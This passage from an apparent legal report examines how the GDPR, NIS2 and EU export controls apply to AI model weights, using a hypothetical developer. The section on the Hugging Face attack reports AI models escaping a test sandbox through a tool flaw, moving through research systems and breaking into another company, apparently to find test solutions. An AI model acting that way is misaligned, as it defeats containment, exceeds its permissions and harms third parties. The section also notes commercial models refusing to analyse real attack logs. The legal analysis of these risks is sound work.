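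The Munich ruling was a first-instance decision and not yet final. The High Court in London had held a week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the works, though it was applying a different statute to a different kind of model. Even in copyright law, courts have not agreed on a general rule about what weights contain.

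### Identifiable by whom

The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide provisionally whether former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. The Board invited them to comment, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes.

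The Court of Justice held that opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports. But coded data is not always personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The duty to inform people depends on the position of whoever collects the data when they collect it. The Single Resolution Board therefore could not avoid that duty by arguing that the comments it collected were anonymous to Deloitte.

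This gives developers only limited help, because Deloitte received comments without names, whereas a memorised web page may include the person's name, address and employer. Anyone who extracts those details from a model can identify the person without a separate key. The recipient's abilities still matter, mainly its ability to extract the text.

The EDPB took the same relative approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* finds the draft less helpful for processors and says that companies need stronger evidence if they rely on a legal ban on re-identification or on a recipient's supposed lack of interest. D therefore could not rely only on its partner's contractual promise not to extract anything. Hamburg's suggestion that extraction may be illegal also carries less weight under the draft.

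The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also write a relative definition of personal data into the GDPR, under which information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that this went further than *EDPS v SRB*, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). They pointed to the Court's statement that impersonal data can become personal when a holder makes it available to someone with the means to identify people.

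Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council's October position instead keeps the existing definition and adds an Article 25a on coded data. According to The Paypers, noyb still thinks this narrows the definition, because user IDs and IP addresses would often fall outside the GDPR. The change would probably have little effect on weights that can reproduce real names, unless courts adopted VISCHER's comparison of prompts with keys.

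### Models trained unlawfully

If an authority finds that D had no legal basis for its training run, it can fine D, restrict the processing or order D to erase the unlawfully used part of the training set. Where that is not possible, the EDPB says the authority may order D to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if proportionate. Authorities should consider the gravity of the infringement, the risks to people, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that D could retrain the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete models it had built from users' photos. Retraining a frontier model costs far more than retraining models like Everalbum's.

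The EDPB describes three situations in which someone goes on to use an unlawfully trained model.

- The developer uses a model that still contains personal data. An order to delete the data prevents the developer from using it later. Even without such an order, the unlawful training counts against the developer if it claims a legitimate interest in using the model.
- Another company uses a model that still contains personal data. It has to check how the developer obtained the data and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check can be less thorough if using the model creates little risk for the people in the data.
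- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation if that involves no personal data, and the unlawful training should not affect it.

In the Hamburg authority's view, a company in the second situation is not responsible for violations during training, because no language model contains personal data. This spares small businesses an investigation they could hardly carry out, but it also leaves them with no reason under the GDPR to avoid a model known to have been trained illegally.

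The third situation could reward a developer that breaks the law during training and then anonymises the model. The EDPB says an authority can still act against the training itself, and refers back to the full list of measures, including erasure of the model. But it also says the earlier violation should not affect the later use. These statements are hard to reconcile if an authority wants to erase an anonymous model. Article 58(2)(g) of the GDPR refers to orders to erase personal data, so D would have a good argument that an authority could fine it but not make it delete the weights.

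### Security and stolen weights

If weights are personal data, Article 32 requires D to protect them with measures appropriate to the risk, which could include encryption, access controls and regular testing. The French hosting company would have the same duty, and breaching it could bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The relevant risk is the harm to people if someone obtains their data. A model that has memorised a few thousand email addresses might therefore require only the security of an ordinary customer database, even if a foreign intelligence service wanted the model for hacking.

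Theft of the weights would be a personal data breach. Under Article 33, D must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 normally requires D to tell the people affected too. D might argue that the risk is low because the thieves wanted the model rather than the personal data in it. An authority could answer that the thieves have unlimited time to search the weights without D's filters, so D would be wise to report the theft.

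The Council's position would make it easier for D to avoid notifying the authority. Lewis Silkin reports that companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The theft of one of the world's most capable models might then go unreported under the GDPR because the personal data in it was too trivial to create a high risk.

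### Developer D's copies in the United States and the UAE

| Copy | If weights are not personal data | If weights are personal data |
|---|---|---|
| French cluster | No duties for storing the weights | Security and breach duties for the hosting company, and for D if the GDPR applies to it |
| United States | D can copy the weights freely | The transfer rules may apply, but D can satisfy them fairly easily |
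| United Arab Emirates | D can share the weights freely | D needs safeguards and must assess the law of the UAE |

The right-hand column assumes that the GDPR applies to D's use of the weights, for instance through the work of its Irish subsidiary.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer occurs only when one party makes the data available to a separate controller or processor in such a country. If D merely moved files between its own servers, that might not be a transfer. But the guidelines count a processor in the EU returning data to a controller abroad as a transfer, so the French hosting company would need a valid basis for sending D the weights. If D had its own staff download them, it would be less clear whether a transfer had occurred.

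For the United States, D could join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Companies that certify under it may receive personal data from the EU without further safeguards, because the Commission decided in 2023 that they protect the data adequately. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to that decision in September 2025, and the claimant appealed.

The Commission has made no such decision about the UAE. D would normally have to sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses with its partner and assess whether local law, especially the government's powers to demand data, would undermine them. The same requirements apply to remote access. In May 2025, the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access Europeans' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there.

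Encryption often solves this problem, but the partner needs unencrypted weights to run the model. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB said it could find no effective technical protection where a recipient needs readable data and its government has excessive powers of access. If an authority found that the UAE government has such powers, it could use Article 58(2)(j) to order D to suspend the transfer. Breaching the transfer rules can bring the GDPR's maximum fine.

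D might argue that the weights are anonymous for its partner, which has no copy of the training text. That argument would be hard to make after *EDPS v SRB* if the partner employs engineers who can extract memorised passages. The partner would find this easier than a customer who could use the model only through a website.

The standard clauses would require the partner to secure the weights and would limit its right to pass them on. That would incidentally make it harder for the model to spread, but an authority would have little power to enforce those limits in Abu Dhabi. If the authority later ordered D to erase the model, Article 19 would normally require D to tell the partner. The authority could fine D for keeping its own copies, but the partner might continue to run its copy.

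None of these transfer rules depends on what the model can do. D would have to assess whether officials in the UAE could learn a German teacher's address from the weights, but not whether they could use the model to attack a power grid.

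## NIS2 and the security of AI developers

The GDPR requires D to secure its weights only if they contain personal data. NIS2 (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires organisations in certain sectors to secure their computer systems, whatever data those systems hold.

NIS2 covers organisations according to their sector and size. Its two annexes list the types of organisation covered, from power producers and hospitals to cloud providers. An organisation of a listed type normally falls under NIS2 if it provides services or carries out activities in the Union and is at least medium-sized, meaning it has at least 50 staff, or more than €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet total.

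An organisation's duties under NIS2 extend to the systems it uses for its own operations, even if it sells no product. Recital 83 describes these as mostly private systems run by internal IT staff. NIS2 can therefore cover an AI system that a company keeps internal, but the company must be of a type listed in the annexes, and neither annex mentions AI developers.

### Which category fits an AI developer

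A developer that sells access to its model over the internet is probably a cloud provider under NIS2. The directive defines cloud computing as a digital service that gives users on-demand control of, and remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Recital 33 includes software and applications among these resources. Businesses that connect their own programs to a model share the developer's processors and use as much capacity as they need, which fits the definition well.

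A chatbot with a fixed monthly allowance fits less well as a cloud service. Britain still has rules based on the EU's first NIS directive, and in *Digital service providers* its data protection regulator, the ICO, counts online software as a cloud service only to the extent that customers get a scalable and elastic pool of resources.

*OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, an online post about the British rules, also considers whether a chatbot can be a search engine, another type of service that NIS2 lists. The post says Anthropic's Claude is not one because it could not browse the web at the time. Claude can now search the web, so that reason no longer applies.

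D has no customers, so it is neither a cloud provider nor a search engine. It is not a data-centre provider either, because it rents its cluster. Building its own cluster would not change this, because Recital 35 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Renting at least puts D's training run on infrastructure that NIS2 regulates.

A managed service provider installs, runs or maintains computer systems for customers. A developer whose agents administer its customers' servers might qualify. A subsidiary that runs IT systems for the rest of its group might also qualify, if the other group companies count as customers.

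The best fit for D is "research organisation", which Article 6(41) defines as an entity whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to exploiting the results commercially. Recital 36 bases the classification on where the essential part of the organisation's activities lies. D could argue that its goal is to make software and that research is only a means, as it is for a carmaker, but it would struggle to name a main activity other than research if it has no customers and spends most of its budget on training models.

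To stay within the exclusion in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, D has to present its internal work as research, testing and development. The more convincingly it does so, the harder it is for D to deny that it resembles a research organisation under NIS2.

### The parent, the Irish subsidiary and the French host

NIS2 classifies organisations as "essential" or "important", and authorities supervise essential ones more closely. Large organisations in the first annex are essential. Most others are important, including research organisations of any size unless a member state decides otherwise.

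| Company | Likely type | Supervising country | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, the American parent | Research organisation | Ireland at most, perhaps none | Important |
| Irish subsidiary | Research organisation, possibly managed service provider | Ireland | Important, or essential as a managed service provider if large |
| French host | Cloud or data-centre provider | France, if it takes its security decisions there | Essential if large |
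| D, if it sold model access in Europe | Cloud provider | Probably Ireland | Essential if large |

A research organisation falls under the jurisdiction of the member state where it is established. D has an American parent company, so it could argue that no member state has jurisdiction over it, even though it trains its model in France. Ireland could respond that Recital 114 treats a subsidiary as a possible form of establishment. That recital mainly concerns cloud providers and similar digital companies, so it is uncertain whether the argument would work for a research organisation.

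NIS2 applies more easily to the Irish subsidiary. It is probably a research organisation if its engineers spend most of their time preparing D's next model. Even a small office could be covered, because the size test normally includes data from the whole group, as Hogan Lovells points out. Under Recital 16, a member state can make an exception for a subsidiary that is sufficiently independent, particularly in the computer systems it uses, but a subsidiary that works on its parent's system is unlikely to qualify.

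The subsidiary would have to manage the risks to the systems it uses, including the one in California. It could ask its parent for better security and stop using the system if the parent refused. An Irish authority could give orders to the subsidiary but could not easily make the American company rebuild its test environment.

If D sold model access in Europe, different rules would decide which country supervised it. A cloud provider falls under the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the Union, it falls under the country where it carries out cybersecurity operations or, failing that, the one where it has most of its EU employees. D would probably fall under Ireland, because the location of the computers is not decisive. France could still inspect the cluster at Ireland's request. If D had no establishment in the Union, it would have to appoint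 a representative in a country where it offered the service.

### Protecting weights from theft

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to a company's network and information systems. These must include at least risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supply chain security, access control and, where appropriate, encryption and multi-factor authentication.

Protecting weights from theft falls within this duty. NIS2 defines security partly as the ability to resist events that compromise the confidentiality of stored data, and weights are stored data. Recital 79 mentions theft, and Recital 88 mentions industrial espionage and trade secrets.

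The security that NIS2 requires for model weights depends partly on the "societal and economic impact" of an incident. An authority could therefore demand stronger security for a model that can break into hospital networks than for one that sorts invoices. This makes NIS2 better suited than the GDPR to frontier models. But NIS2 sets no particular standard for weights, and the security required under Article 21 also depends on its cost, so a developer could comply and still have its model stolen by a state's hackers.

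The French host has to secure its own systems, but it may have little influence over how D uses them. If thieves logged in with a D engineer's password, the host's security might have worked as intended. The weakness would be in D's own security, and D may be outside NIS2.

The duty also does not restrict who D can give the weights to. When D sends a copy to its partner in the UAE, it has authorised the disclosure, so there is no breach of confidentiality. A covered company would still have to protect the files in transit. The rules on supply chain security mainly concern a company's own suppliers, so they do not clearly apply to a partner that receives a model.

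### Reporting a theft

Under Article 23, a covered organisation must report significant incidents to the national incident response team or another competent authority. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must give an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later, the same deadlines as for severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the organisation prevents the harm in time, NIS2 calls the event a near miss and reporting is voluntary.

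*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more precise tests for when an incident is significant for cloud, data-centre, managed service and some other digital providers. A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity* lists several of them. An incident is significant if it causes a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if it involves the actual or possible theft of the provider's trade secrets.

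Weights that a developer keeps confidential are almost certainly trade secrets. A developer that sells model access would therefore have to report their theft without first estimating their value. The French host could not apply this test in the same way, because the stolen secrets would belong to D, so it would have to check whether the theft met another test.

Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the regulation's tests apply only to the types of company it covers. Research organisations are not among them, so the Irish subsidiary would have to rely on the general definition in Article 23. Losing exclusive control of a valuable model could be a serious financial loss. But Article 23 also refers to incidents with a significant impact on "the provision of their services", and D can keep using its model after someone copies it. The subsidiary could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

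### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safety filters switched off. It ran the models in a sandbox, a closed test environment connected to the outside only through a tool for installing software. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) recounts how the models exploited an unknown flaw in this tool and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes they were looking for solutions to the test.

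Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, reports that the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, is based in the United States but hosts models and runs applications for customers in Europe, so it is probably a cloud provider under NIS2. Having an establishment in the Union matters more for which country supervises it than for whether NIS2 applies. The attack probably counts as a significant incident, because someone with internal credentials might well be able to steal trade secrets. HSF Kramer points out that the reporting deadlines are the same whether the attacker is a human or an AI system. If the intruder had obtained personal data, Hugging Face might also have had to notify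 a data protection authority.

Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not mention a cybersecurity authority. It may still have notified one, because NIS2 does not require companies to publish their notifications.

The company also had an unexpected problem with incident handling, one of the measures in Article 21. It wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an openly available model on its own servers. Other companies could prepare for this by choosing and testing such a model.

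OpenAI, the developer, sells model access in Europe, so it is probably a cloud provider too. It is less clear whether NIS2 required OpenAI to stop its agents from attacking someone else. Article 21 mainly concerns risks to a company's own systems, but it also requires measures to limit the impact of incidents on customers and "on other services".

The escape was arguably an incident at OpenAI, because the models broke through a security barrier and entered systems they were not supposed to reach. It should not matter that OpenAI started the models itself, since Article 21 covers all hazards, including accidents. On this reading, a weak sandbox is a security failure at OpenAI, and the break-in at Hugging Face is that failure's impact on another service.

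This reasoning depends on the agent breaching its developer's security as it escapes. If D instead gives an agent ordinary internet access and the agent guesses a password at an alarm company, D's own systems are working as D configured them, so it is hard to find an incident there. D might then have a weaker duty under NIS2 than a developer that had tried to contain its agent. To avoid this result, an authority would have to read "other services" more broadly than the rest of Article 21 suggests.

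It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the escape under NIS2. Hugging Face's losses could count as considerable damage to another company under the general definition of a reportable incident. But the tests that A&O Shearman lists for cloud providers cover the provider's own losses and harm to people, not damage to other companies. HSF Kramer adds that OpenAI may have had to report a serious incident under Article 55 of the AI Act, depending on the consequences of the attack.

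If OpenAI had to report under NIS2, the deadlines ran only from when it became aware of the incident. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, staff found evidence in the logs on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. If OpenAI became aware on Sunday 19 July, its early warning was due on Monday and its notification on Wednesday. The delay of roughly ten days after the escape would not breach Article 23, but an authority could ask whether OpenAI's monitoring met Article 21's requirements.

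A host that rented servers to the developer would have its own incident if the agents broke into its management systems or other customers' data. If the agents only used the rented servers to attack someone else, the host's service might have worked normally, and the host would probably have nothing to report. The same applies to D's French host.

No EU or national authority appears to have announced any action under NIS2 over the attack, though one could be investigating without having said so. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, mentioned the attack in a threat briefing but does not supervise private companies. The European Commission's known questions to OpenAI about safety incidents came from its work on the AI Act.

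### Inspections, managers and fines

Authorities can inspect and audit essential organisations at any time, including at random, but can supervise important ones only after receiving evidence or other indications of an infringement. An Irish authority would therefore need a reason to investigate D's subsidiary, such as a complaint or a press report, and an internal system rarely prompts either.

An authority can order either kind of organisation to correct security failures. If the Irish subsidiary ran agents in a poorly isolated sandbox, the authority could require it to fix the sandbox and might also make it disconnect the agents until it did. The authority could not ban the agents merely because they were capable of hacking. For essential organisations, authorities can also appoint a monitoring officer and, as a last resort, seek a temporary ban on a chief executive or the suspension of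 an authorisation. Suspension would be of little use against a training run, because a developer does not need an authorisation to train a model.

Under Article 20, a company's management body must approve the security measures, oversee them and undergo training. Member states must make it possible to hold the people on that body liable for the company's breaches of Article 21. In D's case, these would probably be the directors in Dublin, who might have little control over engineers in California. According to Recital 128, NIS2 does not require member states to make managers liable to third parties for damage, so it would not give the woman with the alarm button a new claim.

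The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential organisations, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher. The percentages apply to the turnover of the whole undertaking. If D's group had a turnover of €10 billion, the Irish subsidiary could face a fine of €140 million as an important organisation. An authority cannot impose a NIS2 fine for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined under the GDPR.

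### Late national laws and pending amendments

Member states had to transpose NIS2 by 17 October 2024, and many missed the deadline. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 countries, including France and Ireland, the two that matter most for D. Until a country passes its law, its authorities cannot enforce the new duties against private companies. Older laws based on the first NIS directive may still cover cloud providers and search engines in those countries, but that directive did not cover research organisations.

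In January 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 that would simplify the rules on which country supervises a company and give ENISA a larger role in cross-border supervision (*Directive Proposal for simplification measures and alignment with the Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). Linklaters, in *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026), expected these changes to pass faster than the accompanying revision of the Cybersecurity Act.

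In June, Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position on the NIS2 amendments, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026). Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* (2026) reports that the draft gives member states 12 months to transpose it, so companies would not have had new duties by December even if the legislators had reached a quick agreement after June.

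Inside Privacy traces the common framework for incident reports to the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which also contains the pending GDPR changes. ENISA would run the framework's single reporting point, according to EUbusiness. A company could then avoid sending similar reports to several authorities, but the reporting point would not by itself require a developer outside NIS2 to report anything.

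One of the January amendments could bring more foreign companies under NIS2. At present, only cloud providers and certain other digital companies must appoint a representative if they offer services in the Union without being established there. The proposal would extend this duty to every essential or important organisation, although Inside Privacy finds the wording unclear. The duty would still not apply to D's American parent, which trains a model in France but offers no services in the Union.

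## Model weights and the EU list of dual-use items

Unlike NIS2, which can require a developer to guard its weights against theft, export controls restrict whom the developer can give them to. Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, lists items with both civil and military uses, and Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that exporting any of them requires authorisation under Article 3(1). If D's weights were on the list, D would need authorisation before copying them from France to the United Arab Emirates, or even to its own offices in California. Otherwise, only the separate controls on unlisted items could stop the transfer, and those depend mainly on who will use the item and for what.

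### How Annex I is organised

The 2025 version of the list, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, runs to about 250 pages. It has ten categories, numbered from 0 for nuclear materials to 9 for aerospace, with electronics in Category 3 and computers in Category 4. Each category has sections for equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Entry 4D004, for example, is a software entry in the computer category.

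Many entries describe physical goods by measurable properties. Machine tools are listed partly by how precisely they return to the same position, and the Annex defines missiles as rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Most software and technology entries cover the programs and know-how for making or using listed goods.

The Commission usually updates the list once a year to match what governments have agreed internationally. The main forum for computers and electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, all the member states told the Commission they had accepted some further controls, and the 2025 update included those too. If they all accepted a control on model weights, the Commission could probably add it in the same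 way, without a new law from Parliament and the Council.

The 2025 update did not add an entry for model weights. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, which has no legal force, lists new entries for quantum computers, certain integrated circuits and computers that contain those circuits. D might therefore need authorisation to ship part of its French cluster to the UAE. But training a model on a listed computer does not make the weights a listed item, because the weights are an output of the computer and are not needed to build or operate it.

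A further update, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, appeared on 19 November 2026 and took effect the next day. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, the update changed some technical limits and definitions and added new items. Companies that classified their products under the 2025 list have to check them again.

### Weights as software or as technology

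The European Commission defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form. A file of weights alone fits this definition poorly, as it does the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, but an authority would probably assess the weights together with the code that runs them.

The EU list defines technology as "specific information necessary" for the development, production or use of goods. It can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and models. The word "models" here predates large language models and presumably refers to engineering models, but these are only examples of technical data. The 2025 update added "algorithms" to the examples. This probably changed little, since a written algorithm already resembled a formula and still has to be necessary for some kind of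 goods.

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, Kolja Brockmann concludes that algorithms, training data and trained models may all be controlled as either software or technology. He finds that many governments are unclear about how the rules apply to these items. The classification matters because software and technology have different tests and partly different exemptions.

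The software around a model can also be on the list for reasons unrelated to AI. Category 5, for example, covers encryption even when it is only one function of a product. If D's package contained its own encryption software, D would have to check that software against the list separately.

### Software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item

Some software entries set their own technical limits. Others cover software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The Annex doesn't define this phrase, and SIPRI reports that some states interpret it more strictly than others. French and Irish authorities could therefore disagree about whether an entry covers the same model.

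The phrase can be read as covering software that the developer meant for the listed item, or software with features that are useful mainly for that item. An ordinary general-purpose model fits neither reading. D built its model to write software of every kind. An engineer could use it to write control code for a missile, but that does not make the model missile software, just as a spreadsheet does not become missile software when an engineer uses it to calculate a trajectory.

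Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development: the goals, the training data, the learning method and the training itself. Training data is often the clearest evidence. It is hard to infer what a developer wanted from a large collection of unsorted web text, but if a company gathers thousands of radar images and labels each one by type of missile launcher, its purpose is fairly clear. Arms manufacturers often prepare or commission such data, which makes their models easier to classify than D's.

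The word "modified" means that a model that is not listed at first can become listed later. If D fine-tuned its general model to operate a listed machine tool, the new version would probably be listed, while the original would not. Developers sometimes store fine-tuning as a small separate file of adjustments, which users combine with the original weights. That file could then need authorisation even if the much larger and more expensive original weights did not.

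That also suggests an easy way around the list. D could send the general model to its partner in the UAE, which could fine-tune it there with its own data. No listed software would leave the Union unless D also supplied specialised data, code or instructions.

### Technology "required" for a controlled level of performance

The test for technology is narrower. Under the General Technology Note at the start of the Annex, the list covers technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed goods. The European Commission defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

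Suppose the list covers machine tools whose positioning error is below a certain limit. The manufacturer needs to know how electric motors work, but that knowledge is also needed to make machine tools above the limit. If a small neural network brings the error below the limit by predicting how the machine bends as it warms up and correcting for it, the network's weights would be a good candidate for required technology.

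SIPRI says that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they usually fail this test, even if a finished model built with them would be controlled. Brockmann is less direct about general-purpose models, writing that export controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. That is a practical objection to a wide interpretation, but the wording of the test leads to much the same result, because nobody can normally point to a portion of D's weights that is peculiarly responsible for the accuracy of a machine tool or the range of a missile.

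Having many civil uses is not a defence on its own, because under the General Technology Note, required technology stays under control even when it also applies to goods that are not on the list. An authority could argue that a general model contains required technology if the model can produce sufficiently detailed instructions for making a listed item. D would answer that the definition of "required" covers "only that portion" of the information, and that a model stores information about missiles and cooking in the same numbers.

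General Note 2, a rule on physical goods, supports D's answer by analogy. It prevents exporters from avoiding the list by putting a listed component into an unlisted product, if the component is the product's principal element and someone could feasibly remove it. Knowledge about missiles is hardly the principal element of a coding model, although a user may be able to extract some of it with a few questions. The authority's argument would be strongest if D had trained the model on confidential missile designs and the model could reproduce them, because the weights would then be little more than a way of storing the designs.

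### A general model that is good at hacking

Category 4 has entries on "intrusion software". The European Commission defines this as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective countermeasures, and that extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Phone spyware is a typical example. Sandboxing is one of the countermeasures in the definition, so code that an AI agent wrote to break out of its sandbox and copy data might qualify.

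Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and entry 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software. The list does not cover intrusion software itself. If it did, the owner of an infected phone would export a listed item by taking the phone abroad.

D's internal model would probably stay outside 4D004, even if it were better at breaking into computers than any tool on the list, because D designed it to write code in general. The model can write intrusion software, and so can "generate" it in the ordinary sense of the word. But a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, will also produce spyware if given the source code for it, and nobody treats compilers as listed for that reason.

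That conclusion would be less secure if D had deliberately trained the model to hack. Developers can reward a model for breaking into practice machines, partly so that it learns to find flaws before criminals do. D could argue that this was one of thousands of training exercises and that the model's purpose was still general. That argument should be enough for the ordinary version, but not for a special version trained mainly to write exploits, with its usual refusals removed and a connection to a program for controlling hacked machines. That package fits 4D004 closely, and the control program might be listed even without the model.

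The technology entry is harder for D. Paragraph c of 4E001 covers technology for the development of intrusion software but doesn't use the word "required" or mention the General Technology Note, so an authority could argue that the narrow test does not apply. D would have to rely on the definition of technology, which requires the information to be specific and necessary. It could argue that its model is not necessary because hackers have always written intrusion software without it. The authority could reply that a blueprint is still technology even if another blueprint would work just as well. D has the better argument on whether the information is specific, because its weights do not describe any particular piece of intrusion software.

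Entry 4E001 also has an exception for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. If D's model found a flaw in a Californian company's software, D's staff in Dublin could send the company the details without authorisation under that entry. The exception covers exchanges about flaws and incidents with the people responsible for fixing them, so it probably would not cover sending a copy of the weights, even to a security company that wanted to search for flaws.

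### A model fine-tuned for biological or military work

The biological entries follow the Australia Group. Category 1 lists particular viruses, bacteria and toxins, along with the technology required to develop or produce them. Category 2 lists laboratory equipment, and the 2025 update added machines that make peptides, the short chains of amino acids that make up some toxins.

A general model whose training data included virology textbooks fails the "required" test for the reasons already given. But suppose a French laboratory fine-tunes an open model on its own unpublished records of how to assemble a listed virus from synthetic DNA, and the model can then guide a technician through the work and correct mistakes. Much of what the model has learned would be peculiarly responsible for producing the virus, so the model's weights would probably count as listed technology.

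Other cases are less clear because the list usually identifies a virus by name and sets no level of performance. If the model predicted which mutations would help the virus spread between people, an authority could argue that the prediction is information for the virus's "development", which includes design research. The exporter could reply that the virus is listed whether or not it spreads easily, so the information does not help achieve a controlled characteristic. The definition also covers "extending" a characteristic, which favours the authority, but the test was plainly written for machines.

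A model that designs harmless proteins for a drug company would normally be unlisted, even if someone could use it to design toxins. Conversely, a model trained on the production of one listed toxin could need authorisation even if it performed poorly and a general model that needed no authorisation gave better advice on the same toxin.

Annex I refers exporters of goods designed or modified for military use to the EU's Common Military List and to national lists. The Common Military List has separate entries for military software and technology. A model fine-tuned to select targets for an armed drone would therefore fall under the arms export rules instead of the Dual-Use Regulation. Those rules would not cover a model that plans delivery routes, even though an army might find it useful.

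| What a company exports | Listed as software? | Listed as technology? |
|---|---|---|
| General model that can also write exploits | Probably not | Probably not, with some doubt under 4E001 |
| Version trained mainly to write exploits, with a program to control hacked machines | Probably | Possibly |
| General model with some knowledge of virology | Probably not | Probably not |
| Model fine-tuned on unpublished methods for making a listed virus | Only if made for listed equipment or materials | Probably |
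| Model fine-tuned to select targets for an armed drone | Military list | Military list |

### Basic research and published weights

The list exempts technology that is basic scientific research. The European Commission defines this as work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A university project on how neural networks store facts could qualify, but D's work on a coding tool could not, because building the tool is a practical aim. The exemption applies only to technology. The General Software Note, which sets out the exemptions for software, does not include one for research, so a university that built a program to control listed equipment could not rely on the research exemption.

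Software and technology are exempt if they are "in the public domain", which here means made available without restrictions on further dissemination, regardless of whether copyright has expired. Anyone may therefore export a model whose weights everyone is free to download and pass on, even if it would otherwise be listed.

Many open-weight models have licences that prohibit certain uses. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of open-source software, the export exemption depends only on whether dissemination is restricted, so a ban on using the model for surveillance should not matter if users may still share it. A ban on passing the weights to competitors or to people in certain countries could prevent the exemption from applying.

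A model that customers can reach only through a website is not in the public domain, because they cannot pass on the weights. The public-domain exemption also does not cover a private version of a public model. If the French laboratory fine-tuned an open model on its virus records and kept the result to itself, only the original would be exempt. Software sold to the public from stock is also exempt if customers can install it without much help. That could cover a chat application that contains a model, but it is unlikely to cover a frontier model that D delivers under a negotiated contract.

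It is less certain whether the exemption covers the act of publication. The definition refers to items that have been made available, and weights are not yet available when a developer uploads them. The same question arose in 2012, when the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on experiments in which H5N1 bird flu had become transmissible through the air between ferrets. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013 and rejected both the research and public-domain exemptions. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question.

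If the first Dutch court was right, a developer would need authorisation before publishing a listed model where people outside the Union could download it. This would affect the virus model but not most open-weight releases, because an unlisted general model needs no exemption. Once a listed model is public, the exemption also means that later exporters have no reason to seek authorisation. D would need authorisation to send one copy of such a model to a single known partner, but nobody would need it to download the model from a public website in the UAE.

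### The American entry for model weights

The United States tried a more direct rule in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

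A developer only had to know how much computation it had used and whether it had published the weights, not what its model was "specially designed" for or what its weights were "required" for. A computation threshold like this would be consistent with Annex I, which already lists goods by weight, range and power.

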